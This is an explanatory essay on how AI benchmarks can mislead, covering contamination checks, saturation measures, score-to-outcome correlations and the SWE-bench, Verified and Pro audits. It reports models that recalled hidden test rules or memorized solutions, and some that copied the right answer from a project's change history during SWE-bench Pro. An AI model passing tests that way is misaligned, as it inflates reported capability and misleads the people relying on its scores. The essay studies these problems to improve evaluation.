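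The two sides partly agree. Pachocki asked for other measurements too, and Larsen and colleagues note that he listed the neglect of later training among the problems with his own proposal. They expect people would notice the worst gaming and could then improve the rules. They would support even a simple limit on perplexity, although they prefer other ways of slowing AI development. They worry, among other things, that developers would keep discovering better training methods and could use them all at once if somebody lifted the limit.

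Kaplan's point about reinforcement learning has the best evidence behind it. Don't Worry About the Vase notes that OpenAI's chart shows little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later, so the measure missed nearly all the progress between them. Ivanov found in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* that among downloadable reasoning models with the same perplexity, capability rose 52% as fast as it did among the best such models overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the leading companies' unreleased methods follow the same pattern, which Ivanov doesn't assume, a limit on perplexity would at most halve the speed of progress.

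However, these comparisons rely on composite scores. If developers used reinforcement learning on tasks like those used to compute the scores, some of the apparent extra capability could be familiarity with the tests. The claim about gaming is harder to check, because no developer has yet had to keep a model's perplexity above a limit.

### Real gains from aiming at a test

The winner among the 20 variants was still 0.8 points better than average. A developer could make 20 new variants of the winner, pick the best again, and do this for ten rounds. If the spread of ability stayed the same each time, the final model would be about 8.4 points better than the original average.

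How much of the apparent gain is real depends on whether the developer reuses the questions. With new questions in every round, the lucky part of each winner's score would disappear when the next round started. The last winner would seem to have gained about 11.7 points, and 71% of that would be real. If the developer reused the same questions and the new variants inherited every lucky answer, the apparent gain would be about 42 points, and only a fifth of it would be real.

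Image-recognition researchers reused one public ImageNet test set for years, so luck and overfitting could have raised their scores. In 2019, Benjamin Recht and colleagues ran the retest that Koyejo cites, using new pictures. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the models' ranking stayed almost unchanged. The models that had done best on the old test were also better at recognizing new pictures of the same kind, even though their developers had been aiming at the old test. The drop doesn't show how much of the earlier progress was false, because the new pictures were also harder.

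## How can a gain in ability be told from familiarity with the test?

A second test of the same skill can help show whether a model has learned the skill or only the first test. If the model scores lower on the second test, it may have been too familiar with the old questions, but the new ones may also be harder. Researchers have found several ways to distinguish between these explanations without trying the model out in a workplace.

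### Fresh questions

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tried to make their new test pictures like the old ones. They used photos from the same website, uploaded at around the same time, and hired workers from the same online marketplace to check the labels under the original instructions. The accuracy of the best model on the old test still fell from 83% to 72% on the new pictures. With 10,000 new pictures, chance could explain only about one point of the drop.

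One model's drop cannot show whether researchers had tuned it to the old pictures or the new ones were harder, but a series of models can help. Researchers had more opportunity to tune the later models, so if tuning explained the drop, those models should have lost the most. In fact, models with higher scores on the old test tended to lose slightly less. The line that best fitted the results, in percentage points, was

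$$\text{new accuracy} = 1.11 \times \text{old accuracy} - 20.2$$

On this line, a model that improved from 70% to 80% on the old pictures would improve from 57.5% to 68.6% on the new ones. Scores also returned almost to their original level when Recht and colleagues used only the easiest of their candidate pictures. Both results suggest that the new pictures were harder. But the results would look much the same if every model had gained the same number of points from tuning. The new test also kept ImageNet's categories, so it couldn't show whether the models recognized anything outside them.

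Language models need their own retest because they learn from huge collections of text that may include the test questions. *VeRA* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) retested 16 models, including OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, on new versions of math problems. For each original problem, a language model wrote a template with blanks, a program to fill them and another program to calculate the answer. For example, "Alice has 5 apples and gives 2 to Bob" becomes a question about any two people and any suitable numbers *n* and *k*, with the answer *n* − *k*. The researchers used the programs only if they reproduced the original answer.

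| Problems | Original accuracy | Accuracy on new versions | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (easy, widely circulated) | 94.85% | 95.20% | +0.35 |
| Beyond-AIME (hard, less widely used) | 58.34% | 57.30% | −1.04 |
| AIME 2025 (hard, widely circulated) | 79.21% | 72.13% | −7.08 |
| AIME 2024 (hard, in circulation longer) | 84.46% | 70.25% | −14.21 |

If the rewriting had made the problems harder, scores on Beyond-AIME should have fallen too. The edits to the two AIME contests were about equally large, but scores dropped twice as much on the older problems, which also suggests familiarity. However, each contest has only 30 problems, and the error margins account for differences between models but not for the choice of problems. The 2024 contest may have contained more problems that become awkward when their numbers are changed.

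The models stayed in roughly the same order on AIME 2024, but GLM-4.6 fell from a tie for fourth place to twelfth, and MiniMax M2 lost 29 points. The original scores could therefore mislead a developer choosing between similar models.

This check can't detect familiarity with a method, because the new versions need the same calculation as the originals. It also works only where a program can compute the answer, so it could suit a math contest but not a test of legal memos.

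### Equal preparation

Practice on exam-style questions helps with new questions in the same style, so a fresh test may not reveal the effect of practice. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) dealt with this by giving every model the same practice before comparing them. They liken this to what happened after the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, where runners who had trained at altitude had an advantage, and the organizers let everyone train that way instead of banning it.

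The researchers tested 56 base models, which are models that have been through pretraining but not the later training that turns them into assistants. They divided the models at November 2023, roughly when developers began to describe pretraining methods that could prepare a model for common tests. To compare old and new models fairly, they estimated

$$A = \alpha\max(0,\log C-c_e)+\theta N+r$$

*A* is accuracy, *C* is the computation used in pretraining, and *r* is the accuracy of random guessing. *cₑ* is the point at which more computation starts to help, and *α* is how much it helps. *N* is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so *θ* is the newer models' lead at equal computation.

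The lead was at first about 7 points on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and 19 points on GSM8K, a math test. The researchers then trained all the models on about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and about 600,000 math problems for GSM8K. The lead fell to about half a point on both tests, which was not statistically significant.

A further experiment suggests that the newer models had not simply memorized answers. Models are usually scored on two other question sets, ARC and HellaSwag, by whether they assign the correct answer the highest probability as a continuation of the text. Scored this way, the newer models led by only 0.1 and 1.2 points. When the researchers listed the options and asked the models to pick one, the leads grew to 12.0 and 11.4 points. Memorized answers should have helped in both formats, so the newer models were probably just better at multiple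 choice.

Developers may still have made progress after November 2023. The comparison holds computation constant, so it leaves out any improvement from using more of it. Newer models were also often smaller for the same amount of computation, which makes them cheaper to run. Llama 3 8B, for example, closely matched Llama 2 70B, which has almost nine times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

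Equal preparation can also hide a real advantage, since practice on math problems may have taught the newer models to reason better. The method works poorly against memorized answers, because general practice won't teach the other models those answers. And outsiders usually can't retrain the leading companies' models as they wish without the companies' help.

### Private, dated and reworded questions

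Benchmark designers can also try to keep their questions out of training data, for example by keeping the test private, though developers can still practice on similar questions. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) found that the top models' scores were about as close together on private benchmarks as on public ones. But only 4 of the 60 benchmarks were private, so the study could easily have missed a real advantage from privacy. Privacy also makes it harder for outsiders to find mistakes in the questions.

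Another approach is to test a model only on questions published after its training data ends. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, reports that some models scored sharply lower on such questions. It also warns that these question sets are small, so results can be noisy. In the earlier example with 500 questions, chance gave scores a standard deviation of about 2 points. With 40 questions it would be about 7. A fall of 10 points on so few questions could be due to chance, or the new questions could be harder.

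Models may soon become familiar even with original questions. DeepSWE is a benchmark of 113 programming tasks. According to Epoch AI, its designers wrote the tasks from scratch and never added them to the public projects they concern. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) compared models' scores on 89 of these tasks with their scores on altered versions that had different requirements or starting code. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5%, and Kimi K3.1 Pro from 83.8% to 68.0%. These drops could be a sign that the models were familiar with the original tasks, but the comparison had no control set like Beyond-AIME to rule out the possibility that the changes made the tasks harder.

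The same researchers looked for more direct evidence of contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in training data. They gave four base models a few solved examples and a test question, then let them keep writing after they had answered. Some models wrote out other questions from the test, with the correct answers, none of which were in the prompt. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96.3% of HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, including a misspelling of "example". This would be hard to explain unless the model had trained on the test.

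To correct the scores, the researchers marked every reproduced question as wrong. ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.17 to 68.55, and the model dropped from first to last of the four. This correction is probably too harsh, since a model that can recite a problem may also be able to solve it. On GSM8K, ERNIE recited 80.1% of the problems, and the correction cut its score from 91.2% to 17.2%. Those figures imply that it solved about 92% of the problems it recited and 86% of the rest. It therefore did only modestly better on the problems it recited, though it may have trained on the others too. The researchers ignored differences in spacing and capital letters but otherwise counted only exact matches, so they would have missed any problems that ERNIE paraphrased.

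Agents sometimes show a subtler kind of recall by listing rules that appear only in a benchmark's hidden tests. One task in Terminal-Bench, a command-line benchmark, is to harmonize a tune in the style of Bach. When researchers prompted Kimi K3.1 Pro to list its instructions, it included the four vocal ranges that the hidden tests check, although the instructions didn't mention any. This example is weak on its own because the model could have learned standard vocal ranges from music textbooks. But an AI judge found hidden rules of some kind in the model's lists for 34 of 66 tasks, compared with 6 of 66 for its predecessor, Kimi K3. A more capable model might guess more of the rules, but this is a large increase from one version to the next.

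### When the top scores are too close

A test can be free of contamination and still fail to reveal a gain because the best models all get nearly the same score. Akhtar and colleagues measure this problem, called saturation, by comparing the best model's score *s*₁ with the fifth-best score *s*₅. For a test with *n* questions, they calculate

$$R=\frac{s_1-s_5}{\sqrt{\dfrac{s_1(1-s_1)+s_5(1-s_5)}{\sqrt n}}},\qquad S=e^{-R^2}$$

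*R* is the gap between the two scores relative to the expected noise. The index *S* approaches 1 as the gap becomes too small to measure. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation high when *S* is at least 0.7, as it was for 29 of their 60 benchmarks.

That count depends heavily on how Akhtar and colleagues estimate noise. Suppose a test has 400 questions, the best model scores 90%, and the fifth-best scores 86%. Then *R* is 0.39 and *S* is 0.86, so the test counts as highly saturated. The usual formula for sampling error divides by *n* where theirs divides by √*n*, and it would give an *S* of only 0.05. They chose the square root so that a few enormous benchmarks wouldn't dominate the results. When they tried *n* instead, the benchmarks kept a similar order, but only 18.3% stayed in the same one of the five saturation categories. Their index is therefore better for finding which benchmarks are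 the most saturated than for counting how many are saturated.

Older benchmarks tended to be more saturated, although this trend could be due to chance. Saturation was high in 42.9% of benchmarks less than two years old and 54.5% of those more than five years old. Larger tests were less saturated, but this is partly because the saturation formula assumes less noise when there are more questions.

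The index also can't show why scores are close. Five models could all score 95% because they have mastered the task or because they have memorized the answers. They could also all score 30%, since the formula uses the gap between the models and doesn't require high scores. Akhtar and colleagues point out that saturation is welcome when a valid test shows that models have mastered a task.

Harder questions can separate the models again. Cheng and colleagues changed the conditions in 14 problems from AIME 2024 and kept the version of each that an AI judge rated hardest. The top four models were within 1.4 points of one another on the originals but 11.5 points apart on the new versions. On a set of olympiad problems, however, the same method raised average accuracy from 31.8% to 40.2%. The method needs programs to compute every answer, which may rule out the most difficult problems.

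### Does the score predict an outside result?

A law firm could have a fresh, uncontaminated and unsaturated test and still not know whether higher scores mean better legal memos. To find out, it needs a separate measure of the quality of several models' memos. If other firms have already recorded how often supervising lawyers accept each model's memos, the firm doesn't need to run a new trial.

The five models in this table are invented, as are their results:

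| Invented model | Released | Benchmark score | Benchmark rank | Memos accepted | Memo rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | 2022 | 41% | 5 | 18% | 5 |
| Beech | 2023 | 55% | 4 | 37% | 4 |
| Cedar | 2024 | 74% | 2 | 43% | 3 |
| Elm | 2025 | 72% | 3 | 61% | 2 |
| Fir | 2026 | 85% | 1 | 68% | 1 |

A rank correlation measures how closely two orders agree, from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse. If *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks and *m* is the number of models, then without ties it is

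$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum d^2}{m(m^2-1)}=1-\frac{6(0+0+1+1+0)}{5\times 24}=0.9$$

The benchmark appears to predict acceptable memos well, but release date predicts them better. It puts the models in exactly the same order as their memo results, for a correlation of 1. A firm that ignored the benchmark and bought the newest model would have done slightly better than one that relied on the benchmark.

Newer models tend to be better at almost everything, so nearly any two tests will agree when the models come from different years. Suppose release date spreads the results on both tests with a standard deviation of *τ*, and other differences between models add a standard deviation of *σ*. If those other differences on one test have nothing to do with those on the other, the ordinary correlation between the tests is

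$$r=\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}$$

If *τ* is three times *σ*, the correlation is 0.9, even though the tests have nothing in common except that newer models do better on both. Among models released in the same month, *τ* and the correlation are both close to zero.

The same problem arises when researchers check a benchmark by seeing whether it ranks newer models higher. *Benchmark Factory* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 passed 65.8% of the tasks on its automatically created benchmarks, while the older GPT-5.4 passed 60.5%. This is useful evidence that the tasks can detect an improvement, but tests of many other skills might rank the two models the same way.

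Comparing changes in score removes much of the general upward trend. From each invented model to the next, the benchmark score changed by +14, +19, −2 and +13 points, while memo acceptance changed by +19, +6, +18 and +7. The rank correlation between these changes is −0.4. The largest benchmark gain came with the smallest gain in memo acceptance, and the only benchmark fall came with the second-largest. Four changes are too few to prove the benchmark useless, but they show that the original correlation of 0.9 was weak evidence.

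The firm could also compare models released at about the same time, which is closer to the choice it faces when it buys one. Suppose the models ranked first to fifth on the benchmark ranked second, fourth, first, third and fifth on their memos. The rank correlation would be 0.5. If the two rankings were unrelated, a correlation at least this high would occur 22.5% of the time (in 27 of the 120 possible orders). The firm would therefore need to compare more models before relying on the correlation.

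Benchmarks meant to test the same skill can rank systems differently. *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* (2026) examined two tests of how well agents speed up software. Eight systems appeared on both leaderboards, and the official rankings disagreed on the order of 9 of the 28 pairs. Two unrelated rankings would disagree on about 14. The disagreement may be partly due to one test's scoring rule, which gave most of the weight to each system's ten worst tasks.

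These fairer comparisons can make a good benchmark look worse than it is. Models from the same month may differ very little, which lowers the correlation, as it did among lawyers who had all passed the bar exam. Each change in score also includes the errors of two measurements. A low correlation in a small sample is therefore inconclusive, but a high one among many models of the same age would be much better evidence than the correlation of 0.9 across five years.

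## What does a pass on the SWE-bench coding tests mean?

The law firm choosing a model needed a separate record of which memos lawyers accept. Such a record is easier to get in programming, because open-source projects have maintainers who decide which changes go into the code. SWE-bench, one of the most widely used programming benchmarks, takes its tasks from these projects, so researchers can show maintainers a model's passing code and ask whether they would accept it. Engineers have also found many faulty tasks in two versions of the benchmark.

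### From a bug report to a test item

In *SWE-bench* (2023), Jimenez, Yang and colleagues started with about 90,000 proposed code changes from 12 popular Python projects. They kept changes that the maintainers had accepted, that resolved an issue (a bug report or feature request), and that changed the project's tests, which are short programs that run part of the code and check the result. They then ran each change's tests before and after applying the change, and kept the task only if at least one test went from failing to passing. This left 2,294 tasks.

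For each task, the model receives the text of the issue and the project's code from before the fix. It edits the code without seeing the tests. The grader then runs the tests that the original fix turned from failing to passing, which should show whether the edit solves the problem. It also runs tests that passed both before and after the original fix, typically about 50, to check that the edit hasn't broken anything else. The model fails the task if any test in either group fails.

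One task comes from SymPy, a mathematics library. A user reported that the function `kernS` crashed on the expression (2*x)/(x-1). The hidden test runs the function on that expression and checks that it returns the same expression. This test is fair because any fix that stops the crash properly should pass.

Tasks like this are much closer to a programmer's work than the short puzzles in earlier benchmarks. The average project has 438,000 lines of code, and the original fix adds or removes about 33 lines. But contributors wrote the tests to check their own fixes, and probably didn't expect anyone to use them to judge a different solution.

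In 2023, the best model tested, Anthropic's Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the tasks. The score was low partly because the models couldn't browse the code, so a search program chose files for them. At one of the limits the researchers set on the length of the text given to the models, the program missed every relevant file in almost half of the tasks. When the researchers supplied the right files, Claude 2 solved 4.8%.

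### The human-checked version

Some of the tasks were impossible to solve reliably. In one, the issue said only that a setting in a Python library had no effect, but the hidden test required the code to show a warning with the exact wording that contributors later agreed on in a discussion the model couldn't see.

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes an attempt to remove flawed tasks from SWE-bench. The company hired 93 software developers to review 1,699 tasks. Three developers reviewed each task, and OpenAI discarded it if any of them reported a serious problem. This removed 68.3% of the tasks, most often because their tests might reject valid solutions. About 540 remained, and 500 became SWE-bench Verified.

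GPT-4o solved 16% of the original tasks with the best available scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions. It solved 33.2% of the tasks in Verified. Part of the increase could have come from easier tasks, since fewer than 10% of those in Verified would take an experienced engineer more than an hour. But scores were still higher on Verified when OpenAI compared tasks of similar difficulty, so the original benchmark had understated what GPT-4o could do.

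The cleaning also made the benchmark narrower. In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, a review for the research group Epoch AI, Brand and Denain (2025) found that nearly half of the tasks come from one project, the web framework Django. Most tasks are small bug fixes with clear descriptions, because the reviewers removed vague requests that a programmer might have clarified by asking a colleague. Brand and Denain still thought that very high scores would be strong evidence of a useful ability to fix small and medium-sized issues in Python projects without help.

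They also found that the scaffold could matter as much as the model. DeepSeek's R1-0528 scored 33% with Epoch's tools, but DeepSeek reported 57.6% with another scaffold. A company that uses the model with different tools may not get the performance it saw on the leaderboard.

### A function name that the issue didn't mention

By early 2026 the best score on Verified had reached 80.9%, only six points higher than six months before. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) examines whether the remaining failures were caused by the models or by flaws in the tasks. OpenAI selected the 138 tasks that its o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every flaw they reported.

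OpenAI's reviewers found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%). In 49, the tests required a particular way of writing the solution. In 26, they checked for features that the description didn't mention. The other seven had various problems. OpenAI judged that the flaws made the tasks extremely difficult or impossible even for the most capable model or person.

A task from Pylint, a program that checks Python code for mistakes, shows how a test can reject correct work. Pylint includes a tool that draws diagrams of a program's structure, and a user wanted the diagrams to include type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of value something should hold. The programmer who made the original change put part of it in a new function called `get_annotation`, and the hidden tests load that function by name before doing anything else.

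Suppose a model writes an equally good function and calls it `read_type_hint`. Its diagrams show the type hints, as the user asked. But the test file can't find `get_annotation`, so it stops with an error before checking any diagrams, and the model fails the task. The issue never mentions the name `get_annotation`, so the model could pass only by guessing or remembering it.

### Looking for remembered answers

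OpenAI suspected that models sometimes drew on solutions they had seen in training. Its GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. One of them, from Django, required a setting called `edit_only`, which the task description didn't clearly specify. The model wrote in its reasoning that Django had added such a setting around version 4.1. OpenAI traced this to the release notes for that version, which came out later than the code in the task.

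To look for contamination more widely, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models: GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview. GPT-5 had each task's description, original fix and tests, and over 15 turns it tried different ways of getting the other model to reveal details of the task. An AI judge rated how much new information each reply contained. For the strongest cases, another judge checked that GPT-5's questions hadn't given too much away, and people reviewed the examples OpenAI published.

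All three models produced details they could hardly have guessed. Given only the identifier of a Django task about usernames, Gemini reproduced the new rule for valid names and the line numbers of the change. Claude quoted a comment from the original code word for word. These examples are convincing evidence that each model had been trained on at least some of the tasks or their solutions.

OpenAI doesn't say how many tasks each model could recall, so it's unclear how much memory raised the scores. If GPT-5.2 solved all 31 of the nearly impossible tasks from memory, they added 6.2 points to its score. OpenAI said that improvements on SWE-bench Verified no longer reflected meaningful improvements in real-world programming. The evidence supports only the weaker conclusion that nobody could tell how much of a small improvement was real.

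Later scores were even harder to interpret. If all 82 flawed tasks had been impossible, no model could have scored above 83.6%. But R&D World (2026) lists a score of 95.5% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, which means the model failed only about 22 of the 500 tasks and must have passed at least 59 of the flawed ones. It may have memorized the solutions, or become very good at guessing what a project's programmers would have written. OpenAI's engineers may also have been wrong to call some tasks nearly impossible.

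### The rise and fall of SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on Verified in February 2026 and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. Deng, Da and colleagues (*SWE-Bench Pro*, 2025), most or all of them at the data company Scale AI, had designed it to fix several of Verified's faults. They left out changes of ten lines or fewer, and the average solution alters 107 lines across four files. To discourage AI developers from training on the tasks, they took public code only from projects whose licenses restrict use in closed commercial products. They also bought private code from startups. They published 731 of the 1,865 tasks.

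The researchers dealt with the problem in the Pylint example by giving the model a list of requirements with each task and, where it matters, the names that the tests expect. GPT-5 solved 25.9% of the public tasks with this extra information and 8.4% without it. The researchers attribute the drop to tests that reject valid solutions, but some of the requirements probably also helped the model work out what to do.

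According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, the best score on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The starting point makes the rise look larger than it was. GPT-5 scored 23.3% at a medium reasoning setting with a limit of $2 per task. It scored 25.9% at a high setting under the same limit, but 41.8% in the paper's main results, which list no cost limit. Measured from 41.8%, the rise is 38.5 points instead of 57.

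In July 2026 OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Pro. An automatic filter examined the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts for all 731 public tasks, and flagged 286 as possibly broken. OpenAI then reviewed those 286 in two ways. In one review, AI agents ran the tests and inspected the code several times, and a researcher made the final decision. That review identified 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the public set. In the other, five experienced engineers looked at each task and identified 249, or 34.1%. OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30% and withdrew its recommendation.

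Some of the flaws resembled those in Verified, such as tests that were too strict and descriptions that left out requirements. Other descriptions were misleading. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* mentions a task that asked for one space where the hidden test expected two, so a model that followed the instructions would fail. Other tests checked too little and would pass an unfinished solution. The engineers chose this as the main problem in 9.4% of the public tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agent review.

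The 30% figure could be too low, because nobody gave the 445 unflagged tasks the same close review. It could also be too high if the engineers were inclined to find fault because they knew they were looking at suspicious tasks. They were told to form their own opinion before reading the automatic analysis, which should have reduced any such bias.

OpenAI also had a commercial reason to discredit the test. R&D World reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 58.6% on Pro, well behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 at 69.2%. However, Artificial Analysis had already removed Pro from its coding index in June. The Decoder reports that some models had copied the right answer from the project's history of changes, which they could access during the test.

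A model that scored 80.3% failed about 144 of the 731 tasks. If the engineers were right that 249 tasks were broken, the model must have passed at least 105 of them. In about 69 of the broken tasks, the main problem was that the tests checked too little. Even if the model passed all of those, it also passed at least 36 tasks whose main fault should have made an honest solution harder. Copying, weak tests and memory could together explain how it passed so many broken tasks. Part of the rise on Pro was surely real, but we can't tell from the score how much.

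### Would the maintainers accept the code?

The audits mainly checked whether the tests were fair. An earlier METR study found that none of 15 AI submissions was ready to use. In March 2026, METR examined what happens after a model passes the tests. It recruited four maintainers from three of the projects in Verified to review 296 AI-written changes covering 95 issues. Two maintainers came from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one from the documentation generator Sphinx, and one from the testing tool pytest.

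The changes came from five models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. Maintainers reviewed them on GitHub, where they normally do this work, without being told whether a person or an AI had written each one. They decided whether to merge each change (add it to the project) or ask for corrections. METR counted changes that failed the automatic grader as rejected.

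Maintainers don't always agree with one another, or with decisions the project made years ago. To allow for this, METR also gave them 47 human-written changes that their projects had merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. On average, they rated the human changes as 90% of the way to being ready, so many of the rejections were probably over details.

METR used the 68% as the standard for the AI changes:

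$$\text{adjusted merge rate}=\frac{\text{share of AI changes merged}}{0.68}$$

For example, if maintainers merged 34% of a model's changes, the model's adjusted rate would be 50%. The automatic grader's scores needed no adjustment because all the human changes pass the tests.

The grader's scores were on average 34.9 percentage points higher than the maintainers' merge rate before the adjustment, and 24.2 points higher after it, with a standard error of 2.7. These gaps imply that the models passed the tests on about 58% of issues on average, while the maintainers merged about 23%. Dividing 23 by 0.68 gives an adjusted rate of about 33%. Reading the score as the share of issues a model could settle without help would therefore have overestimated that share considerably.

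The standard error doesn't include uncertainty about the 68%, which comes from only 47 changes. With a sample that small, the true rate could plausibly be as low as 55%, which would make the gap about 16 points, or as high as 81%, which would make it about 30. The adjustment also assumes that maintainers wrongly reject good AI changes as often as they reject human ones. Still, even 16 points would be a substantial gap, and a gap appeared in all three projects, from 18 points in scikit-learn to 43 in pytest.

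Some rejections were about style or the project's coding standards. In others, the maintainers found that the change broke something else or didn't fix the reported problem, even though it passed every test. METR also tried a more lenient standard, counting a change as a success if it was more than 80% of the way to being ready. The results were very similar, so fussiness about the last few details doesn't fully explain the gap.

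The evidence about progress is much weaker and can't establish whether the gap between the grader's scores and the adjusted merge rate is growing. The scores rose faster, by 9.6 points a year, but the standard error was 5.5. When METR included only models that had been the best available at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. In scikit-learn, the merge rate rose faster than the scores.

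METR does not claim that the models could not write acceptable code. Each model had one attempt and no feedback, while human programmers usually revise a change after a maintainer comments on it. Better instructions might have fixed many of the style problems. But METR also asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which made the AI changes look better than they would in a normal review. The maintainers also lacked their usual automatic checks, and they may have recognized some of the old human changes.

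The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, so the 24-point gap may not apply to the models of late 2026. METR thinks the result makes its early-2025 finding, that AI tools slowed experienced developers, slightly less surprising.

### Three error rates for the same benchmark

The 82 flawed tasks in OpenAI's first audit make up 16.4% of Verified. Brand and Denain had estimated in 2025 that only 5% to 10% were flawed. METR's maintainers looked at some AI changes that had failed the tests, and found a valid one on just 1 of 27 issues. These figures seem to conflict, but they answer different questions about different tasks:

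| Source | Tasks checked | Question | Yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 138 that o3 did not solve consistently | Do the tests or the description have a serious flaw? | 82 (59.4%) |
| Brand and Denain | 40 that five leading systems all failed | Is the description unclear, or are the tests too restrictive? | 14 (35%) |
| METR | 27 on which an AI change had failed | Would a maintainer accept a change that failed? | 1 (3.7%) |

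OpenAI and Epoch both concentrated on tasks that models often failed, where flaws are most likely. Brand and Denain applied their 35% flaw rate to every task that all five systems had failed, which gave about 6% of the benchmark. Including tasks that only one or two systems had solved raised the estimate to 10%. At the same rate, about 48 of OpenAI's 138 tasks would have been flawed, or 9.7% of the benchmark. OpenAI's estimate was higher because its reviewers found flaws more often, not because of the size of its sample.

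Chance probably doesn't explain the difference between 35% and 59.4%, which is almost three times its standard error. Epoch's standard was not generous either, because Brand and Denain counted doubtful cases as errors to get an upper limit. In one such case, the issue described negative hours, but the tests also checked negative minutes.

The number of reviewers may explain more of the difference between OpenAI's and Epoch's estimates. A flaw like the one in Pylint is easy to miss because the description and the original fix both look sensible on their own. If each reviewer had a 50% chance of spotting it, there would be a 98% chance that at least one of six working separately would do so. Extra reviewers can also raise false alarms, but OpenAI had another team check every report. OpenAI's estimate therefore seems more accurate than Epoch's, at least for tasks that models often failed. The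 share of flawed tasks in the whole benchmark may be higher than 16.4%, since OpenAI didn't audit the tasks o3 solved consistently. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed", although it still gives the older 5% to 10% estimate.

METR's result measures something else. An unfair test may not have rejected any good work, because the model's solution may have been bad anyway. METR's maintainers also wanted code they could merge, so they might reject a working but untidy change that OpenAI would count as correct. The 27 issues weren't selected at random. They came from a pilot and a later check, in three projects that don't include Pylint, Django or SymPy.

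A rough calculation shows that METR's figure could be compatible with OpenAI's. Suppose 16 of the 27 issues had flawed tests, which is OpenAI's rate, and half of the AI changes on those issues really worked. Maintainers merged about 39% of the AI changes that passed the tests. At that rate, they would have accepted about three of the working changes, with about a 15% chance of accepting one or none. The sample is too small to overturn OpenAI's audit, but it weakens the idea that unfair tests were rejecting a lot of code that maintainers would have wanted.

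### Wrong in both directions

SWE-bench has both understated and overstated models' ability, sometimes in the same version. GPT-4o scored 16% on the original set partly because many tasks were unfair. SWE-bench Verified also failed correct work, as the Pylint task shows, and passed work that maintainers would have sent back. These errors may not cancel out, because a model can gain on the unfair tasks by remembering function names, and untidy code doesn't lower its score on the others. In METR's study, GPT-5 wrote noticeably worse code than the Anthropic models, but this didn't affect its score from the automatic grader.

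Whether a result on Verified overstates or understates a model's ability also depends on the claim being made. A failure may wrongly suggest that the model can't find a working fix, especially if it had only one attempt. A pass often overstates the chance that a maintainer could merge the code without further work. It is good evidence that the model's code satisfied the project's tests for one issue, usually a small one. It is weaker evidence that the model worked out the fix for itself, and weaker still that the project's maintainers would want the code.

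### The tests in use by late 2026

No single benchmark took over after OpenAI withdrew its support for Pro. According to the version history in *Coding Agent Index Methodology*, Artificial Analysis launched its index in May 2026 with a difficult selection of Pro tasks. It replaced them in June with DeepSWE, whose designers wrote new tasks, and replaced DeepSWE in October with FrontierCode.

DeepSWE's tests avoid the Pylint problem because, as Epoch AI explains, they check what the program does without requiring a particular implementation. VentureBeat reports that GPT-5.5 led DeepSWE at its launch with 70%, sixteen points ahead of its nearest competitor, but trailed Claude Opus 4.8 on Pro. A company choosing between these models could have reached opposite conclusions depending on which benchmark it used.

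FrontierCode, a benchmark from the coding-agent company Cognition, tries to measure whether a maintainer would merge a change, which is what METR asked its maintainers. The version Artificial Analysis adopted in November has 132 unpublished tasks. A change scores zero if it fails any essential check or if the agent looked up the original solution, and between 70% and 100% otherwise. The Decoder reports that Claude Fable 5, which scored about 80% on Pro, scored 29.3% on FrontierCode in June. The two benchmarks' tasks differ in difficulty, so the 50-point gap doesn't measure how inflated the Pro score was.

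An AI model does some of FrontierCode's grading, so the score is partly a prediction of what maintainers would say. Comparing those predictions with real maintainers' decisions, as METR did for SWE-bench Verified, would show how far to trust them.

Judging quality can change which model looks best. Ehrenberg (2026), in *Claude Fable 5 takes top spot on Senior SWE-Bench*, gives two results for each of four models. The basic solve rate leaves out the judgment of taste and any preferences about design, and the "tasteful" solve rate includes them:

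| Model | Basic solve rate | Tasteful solve rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 56.8% | 15.9% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 46.5% | 29.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.8% | 25.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39.5% | 17.4% |

GPT-5.5 is first on one measure and last on the other. It might be a sensible choice for a team that plans to rewrite the code anyway. A team that wants to merge the code with few changes would do better with Fable 5, if the team agrees with the benchmark's criteria for good design. These results suggest that the gap METR found persists in models released after 2025, although the tasks and judges differ from METR's.

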